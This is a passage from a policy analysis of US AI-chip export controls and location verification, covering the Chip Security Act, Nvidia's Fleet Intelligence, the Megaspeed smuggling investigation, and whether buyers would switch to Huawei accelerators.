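In May 2025, Foster said he planned a bill requiring regulators to write rules to track exported chips and to prevent a chip from starting unless it could verify that it had a valid export licence. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsored later that month, includes only the tracking proposal.

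The second is a form of operating licence. It could make smuggled chips useless to the buyer, whereas a location check only shows investigators where the chips probably are. It would also work better against a supplier that doesn't care who buys its chips, as long as the supplier can't issue licences itself.

A licence check would be the most expensive of these rules for challengers. A check that a well-funded owner cannot remove probably needs a hardened security module, so the cost would be closer to $6,250 per exported chip than to the $125 for software. Even with a shared module at $625 a chip, a challenger would still need a reliable system to issue and renew licences for as long as its customers use the chips. If a start-up went bankrupt, its customers might be left with chips whose licences nobody could renew. Buyers might therefore prefer Nvidia because it is more likely to be in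 business ten years later. A government that wanted both licence checks and competition from challengers would have to run the licensing system itself or guarantee that someone would take it over if a supplier failed.

Later versions of the Chip Security Act moved away from Foster's idea because a chip that refuses to start without permission is close to what most people mean by a kill switch. To require such chips, Congress would need to pass a separate law, or the Commerce Department would need to rely on other powers.

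### The GAIN AI Act and the AI Overwatch Act

Some proposed export conditions concern who is served first rather than the hardware. The GAIN AI Act, which Republican senator Jim Banks championed in 2025, would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before they could export advanced chips to China and certain other countries. According to Mondaq's summary, supporters argued that every advanced chip sold abroad is one that American researchers and companies, including start-ups, cannot use. Opponents doubted there was a domestic shortage and thought strict controls would push foreign partners towards other suppliers.

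The Senate put the measure in its defence bill, but the final version left it out after Nvidia led a lobbying campaign with White House support. Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

The GAIN AI Act might have helped challengers. A dominant supplier with a long queue of American customers would have had to serve them first, while a challenger with no queue could have kept exporting its 8,000 chips. However, even a small company would have had to prove that no American buyer was waiting, and the largest American cloud companies could have used their priority to take most of the scarce chips. The act also would not have shown where exported chips went, so it would have changed how many chips left the country but not the governed share, the fraction that anyone can check.

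Banks's newer bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, down from two years in an earlier version. *S. 4456*, in The Lobby News, describes a review process in the Senate bill, modelled on the one for arms sales, that would let Congress veto an export. Reuters noted in *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, carried by The Standard, that this could make it harder for future administrations to loosen the rules.

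The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. According to American Compass, the bill would also allow sales of other advanced chips only if they did not harm American supply, so it keeps part of the GAIN AI Act's purpose. The White House later added provisions on Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres. Like the Chip Security Act, the bill was in the defence package in December 2026.

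The ban would fall mainly on Nvidia and AMD, because few challengers have much business in China. Nvidia would mostly lose potential future sales, since it had already stopped selling its licensed H200 chips to China and told investors to expect no revenue there, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. The review process could be harder on a small company. A challenger that wanted to sell all 8,000 of its exported chips, worth $240 million, to one buyer in a covered country might not survive a long wait for Congress, whereas Nvidia could.

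The AI Overwatch Act needs something like the Chip Security Act to work well. A ban on sales to China stops honest sellers, but smugglers can still get chips through a buyer in a permitted country, and the ban provides no way to check whether the chips stayed there.

### Conditions on import or domestic sale

Because the Chip Security Act covers only exports, it would not apply to most American data centres. Suppose designers export 40 percent of their accelerators and apply the required check to 95 percent of those. The governed share is 95 percent if the government cares only about exported chips, but 38 percent if it wants to monitor all of them. The exemption also slightly weakens the act's main purpose, because a smuggler can buy chips in Texas, supposedly for domestic use, and ship them abroad illegally without anyone having been required to apply the check.

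The gap would be smaller if designers complied through software, because a company would probably find it easier to maintain one version of its firmware than two, so domestic chips might get the feature as well. Audits, the cheapest option for a challenger, have no such side effect and therefore do the least for control at home.

No prominent American bill would make location verification a condition of importing or selling accelerators in the United States. Such conditions have precedents for other products. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require most products with digital components to meet cybersecurity standards before companies may sell them, with simpler paperwork for small firms. The law is meant to protect users from hackers and doesn't require location verification.

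An import condition would cover many American chips, because TSMC still makes most accelerators in Taiwan. It would apply to Nvidia's domestic sales and to chips that Google or Amazon import for their own data centres. But it would not cover accelerators that Intel or TSMC made and packaged in Arizona, and companies might move production there partly to avoid it.

A condition on sale would cover those American-made chips if the designer sold them, but not chips that a cloud company designed for its own use. It would therefore favour Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta over a challenger that has to sell its products. To avoid this, a law could apply when anyone sells an accelerator or installs one in a data centre above a certain size.

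Extending the duty from exports to every sale would lower the challenger's cost for the $50 million feature from $6,250 to $2,500 a chip, because the cost would be spread over 20,000 chips. The total cost would stay the same, but the challenger could no longer avoid it by selling only at home, and in the earlier example it would lose $30 million. With a $5 million shared module instead, it would make a profit of $15 million, whether the rule covered only exports or all its sales. A government that wants a domestic rule would therefore help challengers more by first making a cheap way to comply available than by exempting their home market.

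## Deciding who operates the checks: the dominant supplier, the state or a third party

A law can require location checks on exported chips without specifying who runs them. Nvidia has begun to settle this for its own chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove the identity and location of their GPUs in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. A government agency could run such checks instead, or accredit an independent organisation to do so.

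### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional tool for maintaining data centres. A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs. The agent records measurements such as temperature, power use, faults and how busy each GPU is. It streams this data, known as telemetry, to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia's technical introduction describes the agent as read-only, meaning it cannot change how the server is set up. Nvidia has also published the agent's code, so customers can check what it collects.

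The software estimates a GPU's location from telemetry and network delays, much like a timed-signal check, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also uses attestation. Daily or whenever the customer asks, the agent sends the GPU's signed measurements to an Nvidia verification service, which returns a pass or a fail.

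The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, gets the monitoring but not the attestation, so a dishonest operator could alter the agent and report false data more easily for an H100 than for a Blackwell chip. Attestation alone doesn't prove a chip's location. If a server in Malaysia answered the timed signal while a GPU in Shanghai supplied the signed measurements, the delay would wrongly suggest that the GPU was in Malaysia. To prevent this, the GPU itself has to sign the random number in each timed signal.

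Outsiders cannot tell whether Fleet Intelligence works this way, because Nvidia has not explained how it will verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not disclosed when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers or what happens to a neocloud that refuses.

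Fleet Intelligence also covers relatively few chips. By the estimate given earlier, smugglers took more than four times as many into China in 2024 and 2025 as it now monitors. Most of its early users volunteered, which a smuggler would have had little reason to do.

### What one company's sales terms can achieve

Nvidia had already tried a narrower version of the requirement. Earlier in 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. The November announcement extended the requirement to neoclouds in every country except the United States, and Nvidia did not need a vote by any legislature to do this. A neocloud that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips has a strong reason to accept. Martin quotes a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server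 company with customers in Malaysia, who said his company would gladly promise to use the software if that helped its customers get approval.

A statute takes much longer than action by the supplier. The Chip Security Act was still not law 19 months after its introduction, and the Commerce Department would then have up to a year to implement the requirement. Nvidia made its announcement 11 days after the remote-access rule for data centres took effect. But Nvidia could have required the software at its launch a year earlier. It acted the day before Huang was due to answer questions from House committees, so the threat of legislation probably explains some of the speed.

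Sales terms can also set rules that no official has written. Nvidia warned neoclouds to limit their Chinese clients to 49 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. The remote-access rule instead limits how much computing power a data centre provides to restricted companies. A neocloud can comment publicly on a government rule or challenge it in court, but if it objects to Nvidia's limit, it can only complain to Nvidia or buy other chips.

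Nvidia's terms may not reach every data centre operator, because Nvidia's chips often pass through server makers and resellers first. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, confirmed that servers found in Shanghai with Nvidia's Blackwell chips had originally gone to an unnamed customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that smuggling happened somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

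The requirement also covers only neoclouds. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that some restricted chips had reached China through research initiatives and shell companies. A shell company that buys servers and never rents them out would presumably not have to install the agent.

### What the supplier learns about its customers

Checking a chip's location takes very little data, but Nvidia designed Fleet Intelligence for maintenance, so it collects much more. A full record of a neocloud's GPUs would show how many it has, how busy they are and how often they fail. If a customer's Nvidia chips became idle soon after it bought accelerators from AMD, Nvidia might be able to infer that the customer had moved work to them. One accusation in the Justice Department's antitrust investigation is that Nvidia delayed orders from customers who also used competitors' chips. Nvidia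 denies this, but the data could help a supplier that wanted to delay such orders identify those customers.

Neoclouds have another reason to worry about sending operating data to Nvidia. It supplies their chips, but it also competes with them through its own cloud business, DGX Cloud, and has invested in some of their other competitors.

The voluntary version has some protections. Nvidia says customers manage the telemetry, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every user. It is unclear how much of this choice will remain once the software is compulsory, since letting a neocloud withhold its location would defeat the purpose of the requirement.

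Customers may also become more dependent on Nvidia. Once a neocloud's engineers use Fleet Intelligence for fault alerts and compliance reports, adding another company's accelerators requires another monitoring system and another set of audit procedures. The agent's licence lets other companies reuse its code, as pkg.go.dev's *fleet intelligence agent* shows, but this doesn't prevent the dependence because Nvidia owns the service that decides whether a chip passes attestation.

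### Nvidia's accounts of what was feasible

A government that lets a supplier run the checks also tends to rely on the supplier's advice about what is possible. Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia illustrates the risk. Nvidia's trade association publicly doubted that tracking was feasible, but Nvidia's own representatives responded to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays Foster's interview in MIT Technology Review.

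Nvidia apparently told other congressional staff the opposite in 2025, saying that locating chips would require entirely new technology that would be easy to fool, according to a Semafor report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Both accounts are second-hand. Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025.

The association's doubts and Nvidia's private confidence could both have been sincere. The association speaks for many companies, some of which may have chips without a protected key, and locating a chip in a test is easier than running a reliable system in dozens of countries. But officials could not have learned this from Nvidia's public statements, and would have done better to ask several chip designers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, already tracks the location of its own AI chips to protect them from theft, according to two sources cited in Tom's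 Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 over suspected diversion and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, American agents inspected a Megaspeed site with Singaporean authorities, and Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list. The Justice Department then took over the investigation, which is now criminal, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws, and in November 2026 the two departments said only that criminal conduct "may have occurred".

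The no-sell list may not have stopped the supply. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed received large shipments of Nvidia chips, directly or through third parties, for eight months after the listing. Nvidia says it ended all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, that November, according to a Bloomberg finding relayed by Freedom Bunker. These import records do not show that the chips went on to China.

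Huang's statements about Megaspeed show that counting chips settles little. He said in 2026 that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its GPUs. In December he told senators that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating, and that it had stopped selling to the company after inspectors failed to get access to some shipments. The best argument for software like Fleet Intelligence is that continuous checks could have given investigators the date a server stopped responding, which a count does not provide.

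The case also illustrates the conflict of interest. At a gross margin of 70 percent, an order worth $787 million earns about $550 million in gross profit. A compliance team that suspects the buyer but has no proof must persuade its own company to give up that profit. Nvidia is trying to strengthen the team with a chief compliance officer who will report to both Huang and the board. In November, the board also set up a committee to oversee export controls. According to Infobae, Reuters pointed out that placing the new security and compliance posts under Huang could concentrate power in the chief executive.

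Huang no longer claims that a supplier can stop smuggling without help. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together.

### Supplier, agency or accredited body

The table compares three possible operators. The entries are inferences from the Nvidia case and from how each arrangement would work, since no government has yet tried state or third-party operation for AI chips.

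| | Dominant supplier | Government agency | Accredited third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Its own chips, if the operator wants more of them | Every designer under its law, but site visits abroad need local permission | Every designer that a law or contract obliges to take part |
| Speed | Weeks, once the supplier is willing | A year or more if it needs a new law | Slowest at first, because someone has to write standards and accredit it |
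| Conflict of interest | Loses sales when it finds diversion | Has no sales to lose, but may have trade or budget interests | Depends on who chooses and pays it |
| Data protection | May see how customers use its chips and its competitors' | Can keep business data confidential, but foreign customers may fear spying | Can keep data from suppliers, but hackers get one more target |
| Openness to new designers | Poor | Good if the rule names no particular technology | Good if fees depend on the number of chips |

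A government agency can also have conflicts of interest. The US government takes a share of the proceeds from licensed H200 sales to China, so it gains when those sales go ahead. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, although the department says its own monitoring led to the investigation.

Unlike a supplier, an agency can demand records from every company in a chain of resellers and refer cases to prosecutors, who had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations by November 2026. Its weakness is a lack of staff. The ten extra employees in the Chip Security Act's cost estimate could supervise a system of timed signals but could not inspect data centres around the world.

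If an accredited third party runs the checks, the scheme needs careful rules on who pays it. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied auditors who measured pollution at factories. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit, even when the true figures were higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. A chip scheme could copy this by collecting a fee on every accelerator and letting the regulator assign the auditor.

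The best arrangement probably divides the work. The state would impose the duty and punish violations, an accredited body would run the signals and hold the data, and chip designers would supply the keys and firmware information that only they have. A supplier could still do its own checks before a sale, when its knowledge of customers is most useful.

### What a vendor-neutral scheme would need

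The scheme would first need a common format for attestation, so that one operator could check chips from every designer. Each chip's reply would contain its identity, a summary of its firmware, the random number the server sent and a signature. Designers could use different circuits and keep their own signing keys. They would give the operator a current list of approved firmware and their public certificates, which can verify a signature but not create one.

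Much of the groundwork for a neutral scheme already exists. In 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, published a general model of attestation that separates the device, the verifier that checks the device's evidence and the party that relies on the result. In Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia both makes the device and runs the verifier. In a neutral scheme, the accredited body would run the verifier instead.

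That body would still have to trust the designers to some extent, because a dishonest designer could approve firmware that gives false answers, or make chips and never register them. The operator could have independent laboratories test the firmware and compare the number of registered chips with the number that packaging companies report.

The operator would also need landmark servers that no chip designer controls. If it relied on one server, an evader who took over that server could make any chip seem to be nearby. Suppose each server has a 5 percent chance of being under an evader's control, and the operator accepts a location only if two of three servers confirm it. If the servers fail independently, the chance that at least two are compromised is

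$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 = 0.00725,$$

or about 0.7 percent. Using different hosting companies would help to keep the failures independent.

More servers would not help everywhere. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to answer a server in the city within about 0.9 milliseconds to prove that it had not crossed the border. The chip may need longer than that just to sign its reply. The operator would have to inspect such sites or accept that it cannot tell which side of the border a chip is on.

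Finally, the scheme would need rules on who may see the data. A location check doesn't need a GPU's temperature, power use or workload, so the operator should not collect them. The regulator could see every failed check and where it occurred. A designer might see failures only for its own chips, because a shared record of everyone's sales would help competitors coordinate prices and could break competition law.

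Host governments will want access too. Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, to help prevent illegal re-exports. If only Nvidia and the US government hold that information, Malaysia has to ask one of them for it. A third party could give Malaysia the records for sites in the country under an agreed procedure, and Malaysia might then be more willing to admit inspectors.

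### What happens if Nvidia's share falls to half

One test of each arrangement is whether it would still work if Nvidia's market share fell from 86 to 50 percent. The table shows the share of all accelerators on which the checks would work, assuming that Nvidia's own check works on 95 percent of its chips, challengers' separate checks work on 50 percent of theirs, and a common scheme works on 90 percent of every participating designer's chips.

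| Who runs the check | Leader has 86% | Leader has 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, for its own chips only | 0.817 | 0.475 |
| Each designer, for its own chips | 0.887 | 0.725 |
| State agency or accredited body, with a duty on every designer | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accredited body that only the challengers join | 0.126 | 0.45 |

The supplier-run check fails the test because its coverage falls with Nvidia's sales. Its coverage in the first row also depends on Nvidia extending the requirement to all its customers. If only foreign neoclouds had to use the software, and they bought a fifth of Nvidia's chips, the check would cover only about 16 percent of accelerators even in the concentrated market. Nvidia's threat to withhold new chips would also weaken as customers gained other suppliers.

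Coverage would be better if each designer ran its own checks than if only the dominant supplier did, but an auditor would have to understand six systems, and a neocloud with a mixed fleet would have to run several software agents. A state agency or an accredited body would keep its coverage as long as the law required every designer to take part. Even an independent scheme would miss most chips if it were voluntary and Nvidia stayed out.

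A neutral scheme might start badly, which is a reason to keep Nvidia's software. Suppose the scheme covered only 60 percent of accelerators in its first year. Nvidia's check would cover more if Nvidia had over 63 percent of the market, since 0.60 / 0.95 ≈ 0.63. At a share of 86 percent, a government should accept Fleet Intelligence for the time being. But if Nvidia's true share is closer to the three-fifths in the Hindustan Times estimate, the neutral scheme would already cover slightly more.

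The government could accept Fleet Intelligence reports now on condition that Nvidia gives its certificates and lists of approved firmware to an accredited body by a fixed date. After that date, the June text of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department reject any check that only the chip's designer can verify.

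## Testing whether buyers turn to chips without the features

A common scheme can cover every designer a government can bind, but a buyer who dislikes the check may order from a designer beyond its reach. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents American technology companies, made this objection to the Chip Security Act in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. He predicted that Chinese companies would market their products as "tracking-free". The rule might also encourage foreign governments to fund their own chips, which would give buyers more ways to avoid it.

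Some switches would not weaken control. A neocloud that replaces Nvidia's chips with AMD's is still buying from a company subject to American law. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), suggests that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could attract buyers who want a neutral supplier. But if TSMC makes their chips, American rules for foundries may still apply. A buyer who wants to avoid American rules altogether would probably have to turn to a Chinese designer, above all Huawei.

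### How many buyers would have to leave

In the earlier market with five challengers, a duty common to all suppliers raised the governed share from 0.725 to 0.925. Suppose a fraction $x$ of buyers, measured by the number of chips they buy, then leaves for ungoverned chips. The governed share falls to $0.925(1-x)$, and the gain is gone when

$$0.925(1-x) = 0.725, \quad \text{so} \quad x = 1 - \frac{0.725}{0.925} \approx 0.216.$$

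The condition therefore still increases coverage unless about 22 percent of buyers leave.

This assumes that the buyers who leave are typical. If all of them had chips with working checks, a loss of 20 percent would cancel the gain. If the buyers of the 7.5 percent of chips without a working check left first, their departure would not reduce the number of chips with working checks, so it would take a loss of 27.5 percent to cancel the gain.

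The less coverage a condition adds, the fewer buyers have to switch to chips without the features to cancel the gain. If the leader has 86 percent of the market, raising the other suppliers' compliance from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the governed share only from 0.887 to 0.943. Losing 6 percent of buyers would cancel that increase.

Counting chips exaggerates the damage if the ungoverned ones are slower. Let $r$ be the computing power that a departing buyer ends up with, as a fraction of what the same buyer would have had from governed chips. The governed share of computing power is then

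$$\frac{0.925(1-x)}{1-x+rx}.$$

| Computing power of those who leave ($r$) | Share of buyers who must leave to cancel the gain |
|---|---|
| The same as before (1) | 22% |
| Half (0.5) | 36% |
| A fifth (0.2) | 58% |

These thresholds apply to bulk monitoring. A single determined buyer could still find another supplier, though it might have to settle for slower chips.

### What would keep buyers or drive them away

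For now, the supply of Chinese chips is the tightest limit on switching. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* estimates that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, about 13 percent of the world total. That implies about 14.2 million from other suppliers. If the buyers of 22 percent of those chips switched, they would need about 3.1 million Chinese chips, more than Chinese companies are expected to ship in total. If the rule covered only exports, and 40 percent of the 14.2 million were exported, the same rate of switching would require 1.2 million.

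Huawei cannot yet meet demand even at home. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company supplied limited volumes to some countries but had no plans for large-scale expansion abroad, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. This could change within a few years, because SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, aims to increase its most advanced production fivefold over two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

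Huawei's chips are also much slower. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, in Tom's Hardware, lists the Ascend 950DT at a tenth of the speed of Nvidia's B300 at a low precision common in AI. The Nvidia figure seems to include a shortcut that many tasks cannot use, so the real gap may be closer to five to one. If so, buyers would need 6 million Huawei chips to replace the computing power of 1.2 million departing orders. Huawei makes up for slow chips by linking large numbers of them, but this takes more electricity. A country that wants a modest system for running existing models may not mind, but a developer training a leading model probably would.

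Software also affects some buyers more than others. A company with years of programs written for CUDA would have to adapt them, but one that only wants to run DeepSeek's V4 model would not, because DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, optimised V4 for Huawei's chips and software before releasing it in April 2026. Buyers can also try the chips by renting them, without building a data centre. Huawei Cloud began offering Ascend 950 clusters to customers outside China on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

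Trust is the hardest factor to measure. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that a rushed mandate could undermine global trust in American chips, and the trade group TechNet raised concerns about data sovereignty. CSIS compares the bill with the F-35 fighter, which it says Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying partly because they worried about American control through its software, though cost was another reason.

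The objection is weaker for a location check than for more intrusive features. Flynn accepted that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, and he called allies' fears about American technology unfounded. He was more worried that the bill might lead to "workload verification methods", which would report what customers compute. A government can therefore keep more buyers from leaving by collecting only location data and letting a neutral body hold it. Buyers will also weigh the American check against the risks of relying on a Chinese supplier.

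### The satellite precedent

Opponents of chip tracking often cite the history of American satellite exports. In the 1990s, American satellite companies helped investigate failed Chinese launches, and Congress feared that this had helped China improve its rockets. In 1998 it passed a law that put commercial communications satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for weapons, from March 1999. Companies then needed a State Department licence to export even many satellite parts, and in practice American satellites could no longer be launched on Chinese rockets.

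European manufacturers responded with "ITAR-free" satellites. The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, designed one without the restricted American parts so that customers could launch it cheaply from China. A Chinese rocket launched one such satellite, Chinasat 6B, in 2007. Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the 1998 law, argued in Townhall that the rule gave competitors a reason to build without American technology. He was urging Congress to drop the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills.

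American companies' share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from over three-fifths in the late 1990s to about two-fifths a decade later, according to industry figures. Part of that fall had causes other than the rule. The telecoms boom ended around 2001, which cut demand for satellites, and European manufacturers had merged into stronger competitors. To try to isolate the rule's effect, the US Air Force and the Commerce Department surveyed American companies in 2007 about how much foreign business they had lost to export controls. The companies estimated about $600 million a year. This is a better measure of the rule's effect than the change in market share, but companies that wanted looser rules had an incentive to give a high figure.

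The satellite rule was also much harsher than a location check. It closed off a cheap launch service and added long waits for licences. The European alternatives were about as good as the American products, whereas Huawei's chips are not yet close to Nvidia's. The more worrying parallel is that Congress wrote the satellite rule into law, so officials could not relax it when they saw the damage. Tiahrt notes that reform took nearly 15 years.

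In 2013 Thales Alenia Space gave up the ITAR-free label after finding that some parts from American suppliers were restricted after all. A chip designer that advertised its accelerators as free of American rules could likewise find that its design software or foundry was subject to them.

### The encryption precedent

The encryption case is closer to the proposals that reward chip designers with easier exports. Until 1996, the US government generally let companies export mass-market encryption software only with weak, 40-bit keys. The Clinton administration then offered to let companies export products with 56-bit keys, which have about 65,000 times as many possible values, if they committed to developing "key recovery" within two years. Key recovery lets a third party obtain the key, so that police with legal authority can read the data. Companies had to show progress every six months to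 keep their permission. Products that already had key recovery could be exported with keys of any length.

Many companies accepted. IBM led an industry alliance to develop the technology, and dozens of companies, including Digital Equipment and Trusted Information Systems, submitted plans. But few foreign buyers wanted a product that let someone else read their data. In 1997 the computer scientist Hal Abelson and ten co-authors warned that key recovery on the scale governments wanted would be expensive and insecure.

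The reward for promising key recovery, permission to export 56-bit products, also lost its value. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, used a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in under three days. Two months later the administration announced that companies could export 56-bit products without promising key recovery, and in January 2000 it allowed most exports of strong encryption after a review. By then buyers had many alternatives. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999.

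So easier exports persuaded companies to sign up but did not make customers want the feature. CSIS draws a similar lesson from the Clipper chip, an earlier device that gave the US government access to encryption keys. Location verification should meet less resistance because it reveals where a chip is but not what its owner writes or computes. Evaders also have fewer alternatives, since a small team can write encryption software but cannot manufacture accelerators. Workload checks and operating licences, which would give outsiders more access or control, are more likely to fail in the same way.

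### Chinese accelerators in 2026

The Chinese market shows how fast buyers can move when governments push them. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators there, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, and had a 34 percent share, according to data from the market researcher IDC reported in Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and had 28 percent. IDC had put Nvidia's share for all of 2025 at 55 percent, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*.

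These figures are uncertain. Jensen Huang has said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is zero, while Xu believes Huawei's share is larger but gave no data. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted.

Location tracking is unlikely to explain the change, because no law required it yet. The United States had banned Nvidia's best chips from China, and the Chinese government made companies seek approval even for the chips the United States allowed. Xu said China could not let others decide whether to sell it chips and should aim for complete self-sufficiency. China would probably fund its own chips with or without location tracking.

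Outside China, the evidence consists mostly of bids and plans. Huawei offered to build Egypt an AI system within 12 months with 2,008 chips, including 1,408 Ascend 950s for training, according to elDiarioAR's *El frente secreto de la IA*. The offer amounts to less than half a percent of the chips Huawei shipped in China in six months. US officials tried to put together a rival offer with Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. In September Egypt announced a data centre that would use Nvidia technology and could eventually cost $1 billion, according to The Times of Israel's *Egypt to build $1b AI data center with Nvidia tech*. Egypt may still use both suppliers. Huawei was also considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin America, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026).

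Malaysia would be a more important customer. In September it was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for a government AI project worth about $494 million, but had signed nothing. Stan (2026) notes in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that no foreign government had openly chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones before. The United States had warned in 2025 that using the 910C anywhere could violate its export rules, so a purchase would also test how far American jurisdiction reaches.

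In November the United States offered $50 million to support the project, which might include American companies. Malaysia kept the right to decide what to buy, according to The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*.

### Whether buyers are objecting to tracking

The clearest complaint about tracking comes from China. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims that someone could use the chip to track its users or disable it remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had any back doors. Durdu (2025) linked the allegations to the American bill in *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms*, a commentary for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

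Two months later, the same regulator reportedly told companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. TRT World's *Huawei unveils new tech for AI* adds that officials had been asking the Chinese chip designers Huawei and Cambricon how their products compared with Nvidia's. The order may therefore have been motivated more by a wish to help Chinese chipmakers than by fear of tracking.

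China's complaints are also weak evidence of how other buyers will react. The Chip Security Act aims to keep chips out of China, so Chinese objections do not show that a legitimate customer in Brazil or Kenya would switch suppliers. Chinese suppliers could still repeat the allegations when selling to those customers.

*Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of Bloomberg's report, cites one person familiar with the Malaysian government's deliberations, who said that it regarded the choice of chips as purely commercial. But the project is also meant to protect classified and personal data from foreign laws. A government with that aim might dislike a chip that has to respond to a server in another country, even if the server receives only the chip's location.

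The remote-access rule makes later decisions harder to interpret, because a Malaysian buyer that switches to Huawei may simply want to avoid waiting for an American licence. The rule could also move business towards American cloud companies, as analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* expect. Malaysia's second finance minister said his country would comply, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

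### Whether verified chips could reach more countries

Supporters of location verification expect it to increase American sales because officials who could check where chips went could license more of them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that without verification, officials must either restrict exports broadly, which creates demand for Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling.

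In an example with invented numbers, 10 million chips a year go to countries that can import American chips, and 2 million ungoverned chips go to countries that cannot. The condition raises the governed share in the first group to 92.5 percent, so 9.25 million of the 12 million chips are governed, or 77 percent. If a tenth of the buyers in the first group then switch to ungoverned chips, the overall governed share falls to 69 percent. But if the government licenses verified chips to the second group and half of the buyers there switch to them, the share returns to 77 percent.

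The benefit depends on officials granting the licences. The June text of the Chip Security Act would not require them to, and the November rule moved in the opposite direction. The Action Fund's confidence that China cannot compete also rests partly on an old figure of 200,000 AI chips a year for Huawei's output. Huawei shipped almost three times that many in the first half of 2026.

### Signals of departure and when to read them

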